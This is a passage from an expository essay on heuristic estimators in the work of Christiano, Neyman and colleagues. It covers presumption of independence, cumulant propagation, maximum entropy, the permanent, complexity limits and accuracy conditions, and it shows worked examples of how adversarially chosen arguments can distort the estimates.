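The presumption of independence also has only an informal statement. If Π contains no reason to think that X and Y are related, then

G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π) · G(Y | Π).

Suppose a failure requires twenty conditions to hold at once, each with probability 1/2. Given only these probabilities, the chance of failure could be anything from 0, if two of the conditions exclude each other, to 1/2, if all twenty always agree. An estimator that doesn't presume independence needs another way to choose a value in this range. If it accepts any proposed relation between the conditions until someone refutes it, an attacker can get either extreme by asserting the relation that produces it. Presuming independence gives 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and puts the burden of proof on whoever claims a relation.

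Christiano and colleagues describe a legitimate revision in such a case. A proof that two of the conditions almost always agree should roughly double the estimate, to 2⁻¹⁹. If all twenty always agree, the true probability is 1/2, about half a million times the default. Someone who knows that they all agree and wants the system to look safe can keep the estimate at the default by withholding that fact.

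The paper also gives an example of a hidden relation in a logic circuit with three random input bits. The circuit outputs 1 when exactly one of two intermediate gates does. If we treat all the gates as independent, each of these two outputs 1 with probability 3/8, and the circuit outputs 1 with probability 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or about 0.47. The true probability is 1/4, because the two gates share an input and usually agree. The shared input is easy to spot in a circuit this small, but a designer could hide it in a large one.

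According to ARC's 2026 post, when a presumption of this kind fails, there is always an argument that would correct the estimate. Even if that is true, the argument corrects the estimate only if someone finds it and chooses to submit it.

Corrections can also move an estimate in different directions, so someone who selects among them can push it up or down. For the equation a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴, the basic heuristic in the 2022 paper gives a 2.8% chance that a solution in positive whole numbers exists. Ruling out solutions where the larger of a and b is 6 lowers this to 2.3%. Any solution can be scaled up to produce others, and allowing for that lowers the estimate to 1.4%. Allowing for the way that values of a⁴ + b⁴ and fourth powers both cluster towards the lower end of the heuristic's range raises the estimate to 1.7%. A fourth power can only leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5, and allowing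 for that raises the estimate to 2.2%.

If these factors stay the same when applied separately, submitting only the corrections that raise the estimate gives about 4.4%, and submitting only those that lower it gives 1.4%. The selection changes the estimate by a factor of about three, but both estimates are correctly low, since there is no solution.

### Turning a true property into a false conclusion

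An attacker can distort estimates far more if the estimator lets arguments change a random model. The Cramér model, which includes each integer x with probability 1/ln x, needs corrections, such as the fact that every prime above 2 is odd. (We can always include 2, since 1/ln 2 is greater than 1.) Christiano and colleagues warn against the natural rule for allowing such corrections, which is to accept any proved property of the primes and treat the primes as otherwise random. The earlier example used this rule to remove thousands of twin primes from the estimate, and a smaller example shows the general method.

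Suppose an attacker wants the estimator to report that 91 is prime. The attacker submits the following property: the set either matches the primes from 3 to 20 or contains 91. The primes certainly have this property, because they match themselves. In the random model, the chance of matching the primes from 3 to 20 is the product of eighteen probabilities, one for each integer, and comes to about 7 in a million. The chance of containing 91 is 1/ln 91, or about 22%. Nearly all the random sets with the property therefore have it because they contain 91, and the estimated probability that 91 is prime becomes

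0.22 / (0.22 + 0.000006) ≈ 99.997%.

In fact, 91 is 7 × 13. Replacing "contains 91" with "does not contain 97" would make the estimator just as confident that 97 is composite, although it is prime.

The recipe works for any conclusion with a nonzero chance q of holding in the random model. The attacker joins the conclusion with "or" to the statement that the set matches the primes over a long stretch. If such a match has probability p, the estimated probability of the conclusion becomes at least q/(q + p), which the attacker can bring as close to 1 as they like by lengthening the stretch. They don't have to list the primes, because the primes match themselves over a stretch of any length.

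Anyone can correct the estimate for 91 by submitting its factors. But an attacker could use the same recipe to claim that there are at least 10⁷³ twin prime pairs below 2²⁵⁶, about twice the accepted estimate, and nobody could count the pairs to refute it.

Setting aside how much computation it takes, the rule satisfies all four exact formulas. It averages a quantity over the random sets that have every proved property, and such averages are linear and leave constants unchanged. Repeating or reordering properties doesn't change which sets qualify. Anyone who proves that a quantity is at least zero for the primes can submit that fact as a property, and every remaining set will then satisfy it. The four formulas therefore don't rule out spurious arguments of this kind.

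The remaining requirement, about irrelevant arguments, is informal. Intuitively, the fact that the primes up to 20 match themselves has nothing to do with whether 91 is prime. But a formal definition of relevance would have to reject the attacker's property while accepting the fact that all primes above 2 are odd. Banning the word "or" would not work, because the attacker could state the same property as "if the set does not contain 91, then it matches the primes from 3 to 20". Christiano and colleagues leave open how to allow the good corrections without the bad ones.

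### Selected digits under all six properties

No known general estimator has all six properties, but it is easy to build one that does for the twenty digits. It gives each proved digit its true value and averages over the possible values of the others, treating them as independent and equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9. It has all six properties for any quantity built from these digits by addition and multiplication. If such a quantity is provably at least zero, the argument π* can be a calculation of every digit in it.

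This estimator still returns 109.5 when a selector submits only the nine high digits. In fact, the properties force it to. Respect for proofs, linearity and the rule for constants fix the nine proved digits at their true values, which add up to 60. The nine proofs are irrelevant to the other eleven digits, so those keep their default of 4.5. Linearity then requires

G(Y | Π) = 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5,

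although the true sum is 78. An estimator that started from the same defaults and returned anything else would have to break one of the requirements. Each of the six properties limits what an estimator may do with the arguments it receives, and none of them concerns the arguments that someone has withheld.

| Property | Attack it blocks | Attack it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Constants (exact) | Adding a constant to the question and subtracting it from the answer | Disguising a constant as a calculation |
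| Linearity (exact) | Splitting the question into whichever parts give the desired total | Giving the parts wrong estimates that still add up |
| Respect for proofs (exact) | Pushing an estimate past a proved bound | Moving the estimate within the bound, or withholding the proof |
| Repetition and order (exact) | Submitting one proof thirty times, or insisting on speaking last | Submitting different arguments that rest on the same reason |
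| Irrelevant arguments (informal) | Padding the input with digits of unrelated numbers | Presenting an irrelevant fact as a relevant one, as with 91 |
| Presumption of independence (informal) | Asserting a relation without giving a reason | Hiding a real relation, or revealing only those that help |

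## Where linearity, respect for proofs and fast computation conflict

Christiano and colleagues' cumulant propagation method is linear and fast to compute but does not respect proofs. It estimates the average output of an arithmetic circuit, which is a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications, given independent standard normal inputs (mean 0 and variance 1). An argument is a list of correlations for the estimator to track, so whoever supplies the arguments decides which correlations count. A bad list can make the estimated average of a square negative.

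### From means to cumulants

The simplest version tracks only averages. It goes through the circuit gate by gate, adding the averages at each addition and multiplying them at each multiplication. The addition rule is exact, but the multiplication rule assumes that the values being multiplied are independent. For an input z with mean 0 and variance 1, it estimates the average of z² as 0 × 0 = 0, when the true average is 1. The estimate is wrong because z is not independent of itself.

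A better version also tracks covariances. The covariance of x and y is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so it measures what the presumption of independence leaves out. Writing E[x] for the average of x over the random inputs, we have

E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + Cov(x, y).

In the circuit (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), the two factors have averages 0 and 1, so tracking averages alone gives an estimate of 0. But both factors contain z₂, which gives them a covariance of 1. Adding this covariance gives the correct estimate of 1.

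Later gates may multiply xy by a further quantity w, so the estimator also needs the covariance of xy with w. That depends on how all three quantities vary together, which their pairwise covariances don't settle. The default is

Cov(xy, w) = E[x]Cov(y, w) + E[y]Cov(x, w),

which is exact if x, y and w are jointly normal. The third cumulant, κ(x, y, w), is the difference between the true covariance and this default.

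Cumulants extend the idea to any number of quantities. The first cumulant is the average, the second is the covariance, and each higher one measures what the lower ones leave unexplained. For four quantities with average 0,

E[ABCD] = Cov(A,B)Cov(C,D) + Cov(A,C)Cov(B,D) + Cov(A,D)Cov(B,C) + κ(A,B,C,D).

A joint cumulant is zero whenever some of the quantities in it are independent of the rest. Setting an unknown cumulant to zero therefore generalises the presumption of independence, although Christiano and colleagues do not claim that zero is the right guess.

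The estimator calculates the cumulants on the list and sets the others to 0. If it receives several lists, it merges them, so repetition and order make no difference. For example, suppose a circuit multiplies z₁ by z₂, then multiplies the result by z₁ and then by z₂. The output is z₁²z₂², whose average is 1. If the list contains every pair of quantities in the circuit but no triples, the estimate is 0. Adding the triple (z₁z₂, z₁, z₂), whose cumulant is 1, corrects the estimate to 1.

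A circuit with n gates has roughly n² covariances and far more higher cumulants, and tracking only a list of the important ones can reduce the work from exponential to polynomial. Christiano and colleagues say that tracking more cumulants improved their estimates in practice, but they report no experiments. They also say that it is easy to construct circuits for which covariance tracking does worse than no estimate at all.

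### A square with a negative average

Suppose X, Y and Z are three quantities inside a circuit, each with average 0 and variance 1. Cov(X,Y) and Cov(Y,Z) are both 0.9, and nobody has listed the pair (X, Z). Multiplying out the square gives

E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 4Cov(X,Y) − 4Cov(Y,Z) + 2Cov(X,Z) = −1.2 + 2Cov(X,Z).

Cumulant propagation sets the missing covariance to 0 and returns −1.2.

Setting Cov(X,Z) to zero by default contradicts the other values, because no three random quantities with variance 1 can have covariances of 0.9, 0.9 and 0. X and Z are both strongly correlated with Y, so they must also be fairly strongly correlated with each other. The average of (X − 1.8Y + Z)² can't be negative, so Cov(X,Z) must be at least 0.62. The same argument for (X − Z)² shows that Cov(X,Z) is at most 1.

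Someone who chooses the list can also produce many other values. Suppose X and Z each equal 0.9Y plus independent noise. Then Cov(X,Z) is 0.81 and the true average of the square is 0.42. The estimates below all use correct covariances and variances.

| Covariances on the list | Estimate of E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| (X,Y) | 2.4 |
| (X,Y) and (Y,Z) | −1.2 |
| (X,Z) | 7.62 |
| (X,Y) and (X,Z) | 4.02 |
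| All three | 0.42 |

In a longer chain, the error has no limit. Take m quantities with variance 1, let each have a covariance of 0.9 with the next, and add them with alternating signs. If the list contains only neighbouring pairs, the estimated variance of the total is

m − 1.8(m − 1).

This is −2.2 for five quantities and −798.2 for a thousand, although a variance is an average of squares and so cannot be negative. Many measures of a neural network's error are also averages of squares. A program that searched for the list with the lowest estimated error would choose a list that gave −1.2 over one that gave the correct 0.42.

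Tracking every cumulant up to some fixed order doesn't prevent this. Christiano and colleagues consider a single quantity X with average 0, variance 1, third cumulant 0, fourth cumulant 100 and fifth cumulant 0. Only the sixth and higher cumulants are untracked. The tracked values give E[X⁴] = 3 + 100 = 103 and, with the sixth cumulant set to 0, E[X⁶] = 15 + 15 × 100 = 1,515. So

E[(100X − X³)²] = 10,000 − 200 × 103 + 1,515 = −9,085.

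The paper gives −8,485 because it uses 100 for E[X⁴] where the cumulants imply 103, but the estimate is impossible either way. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E[X⁶] must be at least E[X⁴]²/E[X²], or 10,609, so the sixth cumulant must be at least 9,094. If the list had also left out the fourth cumulant, the estimator would have treated X as normal and returned 9,415. Adding the correct fourth cumulant lowers the estimate by 18,500 and makes it negative.

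The same fault affects probabilities. We can turn a logic circuit into an arithmetic one by writing "x and y" as xy and "not x" as 1 − x. On such circuits, cumulant propagation can return probabilities below 0 or above 1. Christiano and colleagues believe this is closely connected to the trouble with squares. A bit is either 0 or 1, so it equals its own square, and a negative probability that it is 1 is also a negative average of a square.

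### Cutting off negative estimates

The quickest fix is to return 0 whenever the estimate is negative and someone has shown that the quantity is a sum of squares. Christiano and colleagues find this highly unsatisfying. A simple version breaks linearity, and it throws away the information that went into the estimate.

The repair breaks linearity. Let Q be (X − 2Y + Z)², with an original estimate of −1.2. The repaired estimator returns 0 for Q and 2 for 2X², so linearity requires it to return 2 for Q + 2X². But the original estimate for that sum is −1.2 + 2 = 0.8, which is positive, so the repair doesn't change it. A person can get 2 by estimating the two parts separately and adding the results, or 0.8 by estimating the sum directly. If Cov(X,Z) is 0.81, the true value of the sum is 2.42.

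The estimate also loses important information. The chain of five and the chain of a thousand both get 0, although a more careful method, described below, gives about 1.06 for one and 53 for the other. Returning 0 amounts to assuming that the untracked terms exactly cancel the tracked ones, which is unlikely.

A proper repair would have to change the estimate for XZ. The variances and the covariances on the list are correct, so by linearity the estimate for Q can rise to 0 only if the estimate for XZ rises from 0 to at least 0.6. Replacing the negative estimate for Q with 0 leaves the estimate for XZ at 0, and the same error will affect the next estimate that depends on XZ.

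The estimator might avoid the problem by using fewer correlations, but it would lose evidence. Suppose A, B, C and D have average 0, and Cov(A,B) and Cov(C,D) both equal 1. Cumulant propagation estimates E[ABCD] as 1, while an estimator that multiplied the four averages would return 0. Christiano and colleagues object that the two covariances are strong evidence about the product, even though evidence of this type sometimes leads to an unreasonable answer. They worry that an estimator that discarded it would have to discard nearly everything.

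### Filling in the missing correlations

A more promising repair replaces the zeros with better guesses. Many distributions may agree with the tracked values, and the maximum-entropy method chooses the one that is as random as those values allow. For X, Y and Z it gives

Cov(X,Z) = Cov(X,Y)Cov(Y,Z)/Var(Y) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81,

so the estimate for (X − 2Y + Z)² becomes −1.2 + 1.62 = 0.42. This treats X and Z as unrelated except through Y. The result describes a distribution that could really exist, so no square can have a negative average. Christiano and colleagues think that 0.81 is quite likely the right guess.

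Maximum entropy only partly protects against someone who chooses the list. It rules out estimates that are impossible given the covariances on the list, but a list containing only (X,Z) still gives 7.62 and an empty list gives 6, both far from 0.42.

The method is also slow. Christiano and colleagues say that it needs about n² steps for covariances, which is enough time to track every covariance anyway. Missing covariances therefore cause negative estimates only when someone wants a faster answer. For a circuit with a million gates, n² is a trillion. When the tracked pairs form a chain or a branching tree, a shortcut makes the work proportional to the number of quantities. Christiano and colleagues don't know whether the shortcut extends to other patterns.

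The authors illustrate the difficulty with a network that only adds and rescales numbers. It turns m inputs into m intermediate values and then into m outputs, and the task is to estimate the variance of each output. Each variance is a sum of m³ terms. Matrix multiplication can calculate all the variances exactly, but the authors want a faster method that takes about m² steps. Tracking about m covariances is fast enough, and it accounts for about m² of the m³ terms in each sum. A variance can't be negative, so if those terms add up to a negative number, the estimator must guess the rest. The authors expect that some method can do better than returning 0. They say that if none can, it would cast doubt on some of their hopes for estimates that improve steadily as more calculations come in.

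With higher cumulants, the maximum-entropy distribution may not exist. One example is the earlier quantity X, with variance 1 and fourth cumulant 100. Christiano and colleagues construct a distribution that is normal except that, with a tiny probability ε, X takes an extreme value. This value has a random sign and a size of about (100/ε)^(1/4), which makes the fourth moment about 103. As ε shrinks, the distribution approaches a normal one, which has the highest entropy for its variance. But it can never be exactly normal, because a normal distribution has a fourth cumulant of 0. The entropy can therefore always go a little higher, and no distribution achieves the maximum.

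Meanwhile, E[X⁶] grows without limit as ε shrinks. If ε is one in a million, the extreme value is ±100 and contributes about a million to E[X⁶]. If ε is one in ten billion, the extreme value is ±1,000 and contributes about 100 million. There is no maximum-entropy answer to compute, so more computing power would not help.

In other cases the answer exists but may take too long to compute. Suppose we know the joint distribution of every five of the variables X₁ to X₆, but not the cumulant that involves all six. A maximum-entropy distribution exists and gives a definite guess for the average of their product. Christiano and colleagues did not know how to approximate that guess in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size), but they did not prove that it can't be done.

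### The permanent of a positive semidefinite matrix

Tracking everything would be easy in the examples with three variables, but Christiano and colleagues also propose a test case where it is infeasible, the permanent of an n × n matrix. Each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of the chosen entries, and the permanent is the sum of these products. There are n! choices, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ when n is 20. An argument can consist of the calculated products for some of the choices, with the rest counted as 0.

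A matrix is positive semidefinite if its entries are the inner products of a list of vectors, as they are in any covariance matrix. Writing the permanent of a real matrix of this kind as a sum of squares gives a short proof that the permanent is never negative. But the permanent is defined as a sum of products of entries, and a selection of those products can still add up to a negative number.

Three unit vectors in a plane, at 120° to one another, have a matrix of inner products with 1s on the diagonal and −1/2 everywhere else. The permanent of this matrix is the sum of six products, 1, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, −1/8 and −1/8, which is 1.5. A selector who submits only the two negative products brings the estimate to −0.25.

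The permanent is closely related to cumulant propagation. Let X₁, X₂ and X₃ be normal variables with this matrix as their covariance matrix. The average of (X₁X₂X₃)² is a sum of the same six products, weighted by 1, 2, 2, 2, 4 and 4. This sum is also 1.5, and listing only the two negative products, with their weights, gives −1.

Respect for proofs requires the estimator to raise a negative estimate to at least 0 once it has the proof. It is hard to decide how far to raise it and how to change the estimates for the unlisted products so that the estimates still add up. A large matrix has too many products to calculate them all. In 2022 the authors knew of no efficient algorithm for the exact value, even for positive semidefinite matrices, and the best approximation they cited had an error that grew exponentially with the size of the matrix.

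A better method exists for one special case. Each choice of entries corresponds to a way of rearranging the columns. If the listed rearrangements commute, meaning that any two give the same result in either order, one can construct random variables whose pairwise correlations are the listed products. A maximum-entropy guess for the missing correlations then gives a reasonable estimate of the permanent. The rearrangements for the two negative products in the example commute, but those in most lists do not, and the authors did not know how to extend the method.

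The permanent matters to Christiano and colleagues because its proof is a sum-of-squares proof, a broad and powerful class that can establish many facts about averages and correlations. They say that an estimator that respected all such proofs would be a major step forward. Nobody knows how to build one, but that doesn't show that the basic properties contradict one another.

### An estimator that respects proofs

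In his thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Eric Neyman, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, instead starts with linearity and respect for proofs and asks what other properties an estimator can have. He works with boolean circuits, which take a string of bits and return a single bit. For a circuit C, the goal is to estimate p(C), the fraction of possible inputs for which C returns 1.

His algorithm has both properties. It treats the proved facts as linear constraints on the probabilities of different circuits and looks for values that satisfy them all, which it can do with the ellipsoid method, a standard technique for such systems. When the method finds a solution only to within a small tolerance, the estimator respects proofs only approximately.

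For boolean circuits, linearity and respect for proofs do not by themselves prevent fast computation. But Neyman calls the estimates "in some sense arbitrary", because many sets of numbers may satisfy the constraints and the algorithm returns just one of them. The solution it returns need not treat unrelated events as independent.

A natural improvement is to return the centroid of all the possible solutions. It is hard to calculate exactly, but random sampling can approximate it efficiently. If we know only that the probability for each of three circuits is between 0 and 1, the centroid estimate for each is 1/2, as we would hope.

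Suppose someone adds a fourth circuit, C, which returns 1 when all three of the others do. They give the estimator two facts that hold for any three circuits: p(C) is no larger than any of the three probabilities, and it is at least their sum minus 2. These facts give no information about the original circuits, yet Neyman calculates that the estimate for each rises from 0.5 to 0.56. The centroid estimate therefore violates the informal requirement that irrelevant arguments have no effect.

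An attacker can use this to raise or lower the estimates. If the fourth circuit instead returns 1 when at least one of the others does, the estimates fall to 0.44 by symmetry. The attacker can also submit many differently written copies of the fourth circuit without proving that they are equivalent. When the copied circuit returns 1 only if all three others do, each copy gives more weight to combinations of the original three probabilities that leave a wide range of possible values for p(C). That range is widest when all three probabilities are 2/3, so adding copies pushes the estimates towards 2/3. Copies of the at-least-one circuit push them towards 1/3. All the submitted facts are true, and none is specifically about the original circuits.

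### Keeping every probability between 0 and 1

Neyman then considers a requirement that seems hard to object to. An estimator has 0–1 boundedness if

0 ≤ G(C | Π) ≤ 1

for every boolean circuit C and every set of arguments Π. Here G(C | Π) is short for the estimate of p(C). Respect for proofs does not guarantee this. Anyone can submit a proof that a particular circuit's probability is between 0 and 1, and the estimate for that circuit will then stay in range. But a single general proof about all circuits can't be turned into a single argument that restricts every estimate at once.

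He proves that, unless P = PP, no polynomial-time estimator for boolean circuits satisfies linearity, respect for proofs and 0–1 boundedness together. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. PP includes problems such as deciding whether a logical formula is true for more than half of its possible inputs. If the two classes were equal, an algorithm could count the solutions of any logical formula in polynomial time. P = PP would also imply P = NP, which most complexity theorists believe to be false.

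The proof shows how to use an estimator with all three properties to count the inputs that make a certain kind of formula true, which is a standard hard problem. The formula consists of k clauses that must all be true. Each clause joins three variables, any of which may be negated, with "or", as in "x₁ or not x₂ or x₅".

Neyman builds a larger circuit in which the negations are inputs as well. Each place in each clause gets an extra bit, which is 1 if the variable appears as it is and 0 if it is negated. A clause is then false only when all three variables differ from their extra bits. For random inputs this has probability 1/8. Every clause has its own extra bits, so the failures are independent, and the whole circuit returns 1 with probability

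(7/8)ᵏ.

This has a short proof, which goes into Π. Each clause has three extra bits, which can be set in eight ways. For each setting, giving the clause's three variables the opposite values makes the clause false, so the circuit returns 0 whatever the other inputs are. Π also includes a short proof of each of these facts, which adds 8k proofs. For a formula with 100 clauses, Π contains 801 proofs.

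Every complete input that makes some clause false belongs to a group covered by one of the 8k proofs, and respect for proofs makes the estimate for that group 0. By linearity, the group's estimate is the average of the estimates for its members. None of those estimates can be negative, so they must all be 0. The estimator is therefore correct on every input for which the circuit returns 0.

On every other input, the circuit returns 1, and boundedness keeps the estimate from exceeding 1. So no estimate is above the true value. But linearity and the first proof require the average of all the estimates to equal (7/8)ᵏ, which is also the average of the true values. If any estimate were too low, the average would be too low as well, so every estimate must be exactly right.

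We can count the solutions of the original formula by fixing the extra bits to match its negations and computing the estimate. By linearity, the estimate is the exact fraction of inputs that make the formula true. Multiplying by 2ⁿ, where n is the number of variables, gives the number of solutions. A fast estimator with all three properties could therefore count solutions quickly.

The argument requires the estimates to be bounded. Otherwise, the estimates in a group could be 3 for one input and −3 for another and still average to 0. The estimator would satisfy every proof in Π, but its answer for the original formula could be wrong.

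### The limits of the theorem

The three properties in the theorem conflict only when the estimator has to be fast. An estimator that ran a circuit on every possible input would have all three, because it would return the exact probability, but it would need 2ⁿ runs for a circuit with n input bits. The proof of the conflict assumes that P and PP are different, which nobody has proved.

The theorem also does not apply to the original list of basic properties, because that list does not include 0–1 boundedness. Nobody can prove that a fast estimator with all six properties is impossible until someone formalises the two that are still informal.

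The theorem also covers only estimators whose probability estimates stay in range for every circuit, including circuits with all inputs fixed, which nobody would normally ask about. It leaves open whether a fast estimator could stay in range for a useful class of circuits, or for all the circuits a user is likely to ask about. Neyman's construction uses circuits designed to encode a hard counting problem, so it does not show how an estimator would behave on a particular trained neural network.

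An estimate between 0 and 1 is weak evidence that the method is sound. Unless P = PP, any fast estimator with linearity and respect for proofs must give a probability outside this range for some circuit and some set of arguments. A proof can bring one estimate back into range, but it does not guarantee that the others are in range. An adversary who can choose both the circuit and the arguments may be able to find the remaining failures.

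Neyman writes that he is not convinced he has found the right set of properties, and his algorithm does not satisfy the additional properties he suggests. Later in 2024, Christiano and colleagues still described a heuristic estimator as a hypothetical algorithm.

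## Checking whether the estimator can predict its own errors

Linearity and respect for proofs don't narrow the choice of estimator much, as Neyman's algorithms show. In their 2024 paper, Christiano and colleagues look for a further property that would. They start from the informal principle of unpredictable errors, under which a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If an estimate is probably too low given the arguments the estimator already has, the estimate should be higher.

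### The law of iterated expectations

The principle comes from probability theory. Before you roll two dice, the expected total is 7. Once the first die shows k, the expected total becomes k + 3.5, which can be anything from 4.5 to 9.5. These six possible expectations average 7, the number you started with. The law of iterated expectations says that this always happens:

E[ E[Y | more information] | less information ] = E[Y | less information].

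A person who follows the rules of probability may be sure that their estimate will change, but they can't expect it to rise on average, because if they did, they would raise it now.

Christiano and colleagues carry the law over to heuristic estimators and call the result iterated estimation. For every quantity Y and all sets of arguments Π′ and Π, with Π′ contained in Π,

G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′).

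Here the estimator has only the arguments in Π′, and the quantity to estimate is the output it would give if it had all of Π. In the digit example, let Π′ contain the proof that the sixth digit of √101 is 5, and let Π also contain the proof about √102. The estimate given Π′ is 90.5, so iterated estimation requires

G( G(Y | π₁₀₁, π₁₀₂) | π₁₀₁ ) = 90.5.

The inner estimate is 90, because the sixth digit of √102 is 4. The outer estimate is therefore wrong by 0.5. The estimator should make this error, because avoiding it would require using π₁₀₂, which appears in the question but is not one of the outer estimator's arguments.

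Error orthogonality extends the idea to products. It requires that, for all quantities X and Y and all sets Π₁ and Π₂ contained in Π,

G( (Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂ ) = 0.

The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y, and the second is an estimate of some other quantity X. If the product had a positive estimate, a high estimate of X would be a sign that the estimate of Y was too low. Adding a small multiple of X's estimate to Y's would then improve the estimate of Y.

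The conditions on the argument sets matter. Let Y be the sum of all twenty digits and X the sixth digit of √101. Christiano and colleagues consider four combinations, two of which break the conditions.

| Arguments for Y (Π) | Arguments for X (Π₁) | Outer arguments (Π₂) | Estimate of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₁₀₁ | π₁₀₁ | π₁₀₁ | 0 |
| π₁₀₁ | π₁₀₁ | None | 0 |
| None | None | π₁₀₁ | 2.25 |
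| None | π₁₀₁ | None | 8.25 |

When all three sets contain the proof, the estimate of X is 5 and the expected error on Y is 0. When only the outer set lacks the proof, the digit is an unknown number d, and the inner estimate of Y is d + 85.5. The error in that estimate depends only on the other nineteen digits, so its expected value is 0 whatever d is.

The result of 2.25 arises when the outer set contains a proof that Π lacks. The outer estimate of Y is 90.5, while the two inner estimates are the defaults of 90 and 4.5, so the product is

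(90.5 − 90) × 4.5 = 2.25.

This is no fault in the estimator. Somebody who has an extra proof can predict the errors of somebody who doesn't.

In the last combination, the estimate of X uses a proof that the estimate of Y ignores. The expected error on Y is d − 4.5, and the average of d(d − 4.5) over the ten possible digits is 8.25. Christiano and colleagues say only that the result is positive. To remove the correlation, the estimator would have to add d − 4.5 to its estimate of Y, as it does when π₁₀₁ is in Π.

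### Two objections

Christiano and colleagues raise two objections to these properties. One is that a programmer might satisfy them by special-casing. Given arguments Π′, the program could check whether the quantity it is estimating has the form G(Y | Π), where Π contains Π′, and if so return G(Y | Π′). It would then satisfy iterated estimation without being any better at estimating anything else.

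Christiano and colleagues compare this with a proof verifier. Any statement and purported proof of it give rise to the claim "if the verifier accepts this proof, the statement is true". If the verifier is sound, every such claim has a proof, because either the purported proof is valid and establishes the statement, or a record of the verifier's run shows that the verifier rejected it. A programmer could special-case these claims so that the verifier accepts them without checking a proof, but the verifier should check their proofs as it checks any others. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether special-casing would still work for an estimator that also had to be linear and respect proofs.

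The other objection is that both properties constrain the estimator only on expressions that contain its own code. Someone designing an estimator doesn't have that code yet, and wants to know what the estimator should return for simple quantities.

The digit example shows that an estimator can satisfy both properties and still make predictable errors. Suppose an estimator assigns higher probabilities to high digits, so that each unproved digit has a default of 7 instead of 4.5. Its first estimate for the sum is 140, and the twenty proofs bring this down to 78, an average drop of about 3 per proof. But if it applies the same probabilities to its own later estimates, the expected drop is zero. It therefore satisfies both properties, although anyone who watched it work through a few such sums could predict its errors.

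### Testing errors over a distribution

Christiano and colleagues therefore try an objective version, which they call accuracy. It replaces the outer estimate with a real average over a stated distribution D of problems. Let f be an estimator and let X be a predictor, meaning any number that one can calculate from the problem. Then f is X-accurate over D if

E[ (Y − f) · X ] = 0,

where the average is over problems drawn from D. Taking X = 1 gives 1-accuracy, which means that f is right on average. Taking X = f gives self-accuracy, which means that the size of the estimate carries no information about its error. The estimator with a default of 7 fails the test for 1-accuracy on uniformly random digits, because its estimates are too high by 2.5 per unproved digit.

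A small example in the paper shows how these conditions differ. Suppose Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent standard normal variables, and the estimator is f = 3c₂. Its error is Y − f = 2c₁.

- The average of 2c₁ is 0, so f is 1-accurate.
- The average of 2c₁ × 3c₂ is 0, so f is self-accurate.
- The average of 2c₁ × c₁ is 2, so f is not c₁-accurate.

We can also use the failure to repair the estimator. The best multiple of X to add is E[(Y − f)X]/E[X²], which is 2 here, and adding 2c₁ gives Y exactly. If we had started with f = 6c₂, the average of f times its error would have been −18. The average of f² is 36, so the same formula with f in place of X gives −1/2, and subtracting half of f gives 3c₂.

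Christiano and colleagues prove that an estimator is accurate for a set of predictors exactly when adding a combination of those predictors can't reduce its mean squared error. Least-squares regression, the standard way to fit a weighted sum of predictors, has this property by construction, so it looks like a natural way to merge several arguments into one estimate.

Accuracy can be applied to G by treating an argument as a program that runs on each problem in the distribution. G is X-accurate if there is a short set of arguments that makes its estimates X-accurate, and they remain so whatever other arguments are added. The quantifiers come in the same order as in the robustness goal. "Short" means that running the arguments takes at most polynomially longer than calculating X. Without this limit, the arguments could simply calculate Y.

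### Products of normal variables

The paper then tests whether accuracy is achievable. One test problem is to estimate the average of a product of n jointly normal variables with mean 0. This problem isolates the difficulty of multiplication in a circuit, since additions are easy to handle because averages are linear.

A theorem that Isserlis published in 1918 gives the average as a sum with one term for each way of splitting the variables into pairs. Each term is the product of the pairs' covariances. Four variables have three pairings, as in the formula for E[ABCD] given earlier, but twenty variables have 654,729,075. An argument here adds up the terms for some of the pairings. Christiano and colleagues draw each covariance independently from a standard normal distribution and make the variances large enough for the covariance matrix to be valid.

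Under this distribution, the terms for different pairings are uncorrelated, so any one partial sum is both 1-accurate and self-accurate. Difficulties begin when someone submits two. With four variables, call the three terms p, q and r, so that Y = p + q + r. Suppose one argument gives the total X₁ = p + q and another gives X₂ = q + r. Adding the totals counts q twice. The error is −q, and the average of −q(p + q) is −1, so the result isn't X₁-accurate. Regression instead gives

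(2/3)(X₁ + X₂) = (2p + 4q + 2r)/3.

The error is now (p − q + r)/3, which is uncorrelated with both totals.

The weights of 2/3 depend on how many pairings the two arguments share. The shared pairings are easy to count here, but a short argument can cover a huge number of pairings. For example, someone can divide 100 variables into 25 groups of four, add up the three terms for each group and multiply the 25 results. This calculation covers 3²⁵ pairings, or about 850 billion.

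Christiano and colleagues prove that counting the pairings shared by two such arguments is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of any logical formula. They build two arguments from a formula. The pairings in the first correspond to the ways of setting the variables to true or false. The pairings in the second correspond to the ways of making each clause true, where a variable may have different values in different clauses. A pairing in both corresponds to a consistent setting that satisfies the whole formula, so the number of shared pairings is the number of solutions.

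It follows that computing an accurate linear estimator, meaning a weighted sum of the submitted totals, is #P-hard even with two arguments. The result doesn't rule out a fast method that merges the arguments in some other way, but Christiano and colleagues conjecture that none exists.

### Approximate accuracy

They then relax the requirement. An estimator f is approximately X-accurate, with tolerance ε, if

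(E[(Y − f)X])² ≤ ε² · E[X²] · E[f²].

Approximate accuracy means that the best correction using X is typically no larger than ε times f. This is easier to achieve, because one can estimate the overlap between two arguments by drawing random pairings from one and checking how many belong to the other. Regression with the estimated overlaps gives an estimator that, with high probability, is approximately accurate for every submitted argument and for itself.

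The method runs in polynomial time only if the arguments are not too similar. The bound on the number of samples grows with 1/σ⁴, where σ measures how far the arguments are from being redundant. For two arguments of equal size, σ is the share of pairings they don't have in common. Raising the overlap from 90% to 99% cuts σ from 0.1 to 0.01 and multiplies the bound by 10,000. If two exponentially large arguments differ by a single pairing, σ is exponentially small, so the bound is exponentially large. An adversary who supplies the arguments could therefore try to stall the estimator by submitting near-duplicates.

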